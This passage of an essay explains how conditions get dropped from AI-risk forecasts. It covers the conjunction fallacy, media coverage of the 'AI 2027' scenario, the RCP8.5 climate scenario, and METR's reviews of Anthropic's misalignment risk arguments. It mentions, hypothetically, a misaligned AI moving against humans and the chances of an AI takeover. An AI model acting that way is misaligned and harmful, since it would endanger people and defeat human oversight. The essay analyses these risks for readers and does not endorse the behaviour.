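Now picture 1,000 possible futures that match these beliefs. Companies build the AI in 500 of them, it is misaligned in 150 of those, and a catastrophe follows in 30. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer:

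0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 per cent

| Chance of a catastrophe of this kind | Futures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| If companies build very capable AI | 30 of 500 | 6% |
| If they build it and it is misaligned | 30 of 150 | 20% |

All three figures are correct, so the forecaster can honestly tell a journalist "20 per cent, if the AI turns out misaligned". Even if the article keeps the condition, a reader may leave it out and tell a friend that an expert sees a one in five chance of catastrophe. That is almost seven times the forecaster's overall figure, although everyone repeated the number correctly.

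Reporting only the 3 per cent avoids that mistake but hides how a government could reduce the risk. A law that delayed the AI might halve the chance that companies build it by 2040, and a research programme might halve the chance that it is misaligned. Either would cut the overall risk to 1.5 per cent. But if companies built the AI by 2040 anyway, the risk would be 6 per cent under the delay law and 3 per cent with the research programme. A minister who had seen only the overall figure could not see this difference.

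The overall figure can also rise without the forecaster becoming more worried about misalignment. If companies announce that they have built the AI, the figure goes from 3 per cent to 6. The 3 per cent also leaves out other risks from AI, such as a terrorist using a system that does exactly what it is told.

Some people publish their estimates step by step. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that today's AI systems nearly always try to do what their developers and users intend. If that is true, RohanS estimated a chance of about 80 per cent that it will stay true up to early superintelligence. The chance that both are true is therefore about 72 per cent, so quoting only the 80 per cent would overstate RohanS's optimism.

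Arguments that AI is safe also have steps, so the same multiplication applies to them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, a company that is 95 per cent confident in each can be only about 70 per cent confident in the conclusion. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, it would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component. An argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim could justify more confidence.

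### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an invented woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared about social justice as a student. They asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

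This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The extra detail fits the description of Linda, so the longer answer feels right, even though every added detail is one more thing that has to be true.

Some students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their choice reasonable. But that reading can't explain what Tversky and Kahneman found among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were several times higher, apparently because an invasion would be a reason to suspend relations.

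AI researchers may have done something similar in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, where the median chance of extinction was higher when the question named a cause. A vivid account of how AI kills everyone, with dates and a named company, could also persuade readers who would dismiss the general claim that AI might somehow do so. This isn't necessarily foolish, since someone who couldn't think of any way for it to happen has a reason to raise their estimate after reading about one. But their estimate for the general claim should then be at least as high as their estimate for that story, because the general claim covers that story and all the others.

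### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI companies automate their own research, which sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The story has two endings, a "race" that goes badly for humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown".

The five authors called the scenario their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Both can be right, because the most likely single scenario may still be unlikely. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people), but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

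The difference between a mode and a median is easy to miss. Someone might give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029 and 40 per cent later or never. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, yet there is a 75 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode, and because "it would be annoying to change".

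They wrote the scenario one period at a time, in order, which may also have made it too fast. If writers choose the most likely next event each time, they leave out most of the delays. A builder may have a 70 per cent chance of finishing any one job on time, but the chance of finishing all ten of ten such jobs on time is under 3 per cent, if one delay doesn't make another more likely.

Several news outlets turned the scenario into something firmer:

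- eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the authors had predicted fully autonomous coding, the trigger for the explosion, "would likely occur by 2027". It also called 2027 a "central estimate", which sounds like a median.
- The Argentine outlet Perfil put the day AI kills us all and the year 2027 into one headline, *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate a todos* (2026). Alexander had written that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. The article itself explains that the authors don't say this will happen and don't know when AGI will arrive.
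- iDNES.cz's *Bill Gates tvrdí, že šéfové technologických firem bagatelizují hrozbu umělé inteligence* (2026) described a manifesto, backed by many experts, according to which AI could soon destroy humanity. That makes a story by five people sound like a joint declaration by the field.

The authors are partly to blame, since they gave their story a year for a title and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". But they also had a good reason to be specific. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but argued that working through a detailed story is valuable even if the story is unlikely. One benefit is that people can check it against events. In November 2026, after METR published an estimate of how fast AI was advancing at Anthropic, the authors could calculate that AI's speedup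 of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. The forecast includes a condition in brackets, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the headline omits it: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo also left it out of a similar sentence quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

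The missing condition matters because a slowdown was a real possibility. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. A reader who sees only the headline may conclude that nobody can change the date, which is close to the opposite of what people calling for a slowdown believe.

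The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". Climate researchers have had the same problem with one of their scenarios.

### "Business as usual" in climate research

RCP8.5 is a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate modellers have used since about 2011. The number is the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the scenario, assumed that governments adopt no climate policies, the population grows to about 12 billion, technology improves slowly and people burn far more coal. It was a way to study what would happen if all of these assumptions came true.

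Many scientists, officials and journalists came to call this scenario "business as usual", a phrase Riahi and colleagues had used themselves. It sounds like a condition ("if we carry on as we are"), but it leaves out the conditions about population, technology and coal. People can then easily drop the "if" altogether and say that "the world is heading for nearly 5 degrees of warming".

In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this use of the scenario misleading. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, while the policies of the time put the world on course for around 3 degrees of warming. Other researchers replied that emissions up to 2020 had stayed close to RCP8.5 and that the scenario was still useful for studying the decades to mid-century. Both sides have a point, because a scenario can be worth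 studying without being the most likely outcome. The problem was the label, which led readers to think that RCP8.5 was the most likely outcome.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on the experience of environmental policy, its two writers' field, to criticise forecasts of AI catastrophe. It argues that people should examine the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. This advice would be as useful to a worried reader as to sceptics like the writers.

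### A reassurance that depends on weak models

Dropping a condition can also make a danger sound smaller than it is. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Two METR staff members and METR's head reviewed the argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training.

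"METR agrees that the risk is low" is therefore accurate, but it leaves out the condition the claim depends on, which is what a reader most needs to know. Similarly, a parent can say that the medicines are safe because the baby can't climb yet. The cupboard is unlocked, so the statement will stop being true in a few months even if nobody does anything wrong.

Anthropic's own argument contains an "if" of this kind. Anthropic considers severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but if it did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the catastrophic harm would be mitigated. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the first judgement, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Their review was fairly light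 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not ask for any cuts.

METR has reached this kind of conclusion more than once. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and relied on other signs that the model couldn't do such work in key fields. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but only for the models as of 15 July. It thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

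Such a reassurance goes out of date sooner if the models improve faster, and their rate of improvement is hard to judge from outside. On the same day in November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it used to be, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own models later that month and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

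A newspaper could keep the condition in two sentences: "METR thinks the models Anthropic had in July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because they were not capable enough. That judgement does not cover later, more capable models."

### Ways to keep the "if"

Writers can keep readers from missing the "if" in a risk claim in several ways. Researchers have tested two of them on people without special training, though with medical information rather than claims about AI.

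| Method | Example, using the invented forecast | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the condition first | "If very capable AI is misaligned, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe." | Advice |
| Say how likely the condition is | "Companies build misaligned AI in 150 of 1,000 futures, and 30 of those end in catastrophe." | Experiments with medical tests |
| Say what would change the conclusion | "The risk doubles to 6 per cent once companies have built the AI." | Advice |
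| Give the number for "if" and "if not" | "The risk by 2040 is 6 per cent if companies build the AI by then, and zero by this route if they don't." | Trial with drug information |

US government guidelines on plain language recommend putting the main point before any conditions, except when a condition is short and readers need to see it first to avoid being misled. Most conditions in claims about AI risk seem to fit this exception. But people may still drop the condition when they repeat the claim, even if it comes first. They might be more likely to keep it if it is part of the subject, as in "a misaligned AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe", though this is a guess.

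The evidence is much better for using counts to show how likely a condition is. In a typical experiment, people learn how common a disease is and how accurate the test is, then work out the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. In a 2017 analysis of many such experiments, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4 per cent of people got the answer right when given percentages, and about 24 per cent when given counts such as "10 out of every 1,000 people". Tversky and Kahneman had also found that the conjunction fallacy became less common when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

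So counts help a lot, but three quarters of people still got the medical problem wrong. Counts can also mislead in forecasts about AI, because "30 of 1,000 futures" can look as though somebody counted the futures. A writer has to add that the figures express one person's beliefs. Barrett and colleagues suggest using pictures rather than text to show executives how much confidence there is in a safety case, and pictures might help other readers too. A tree diagram that splits 1,000 futures at each step would keep every condition visible.

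Giving people both numbers worked well in a trial that Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published in 2009. Some people saw ordinary advertisements for two heartburn drugs, while others saw a simple table of what happened to patients with and without each drug. When asked which drug they would take, 68 per cent of those who saw the table chose the more effective one, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the advertisements. But the drug figures came from clinical trials, and no one can run a trial that compares the world with and without advanced AI.

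Even so, an expert who gives a number for the risk if a condition holds can usually say something about the risk if it doesn't. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the introduction to Paul Christiano's autumn lectures, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. With realistic policies, Christiano still considers the risk "exceptionally high". A voter deciding whether those policies are worth adopting would need a number for that case too.
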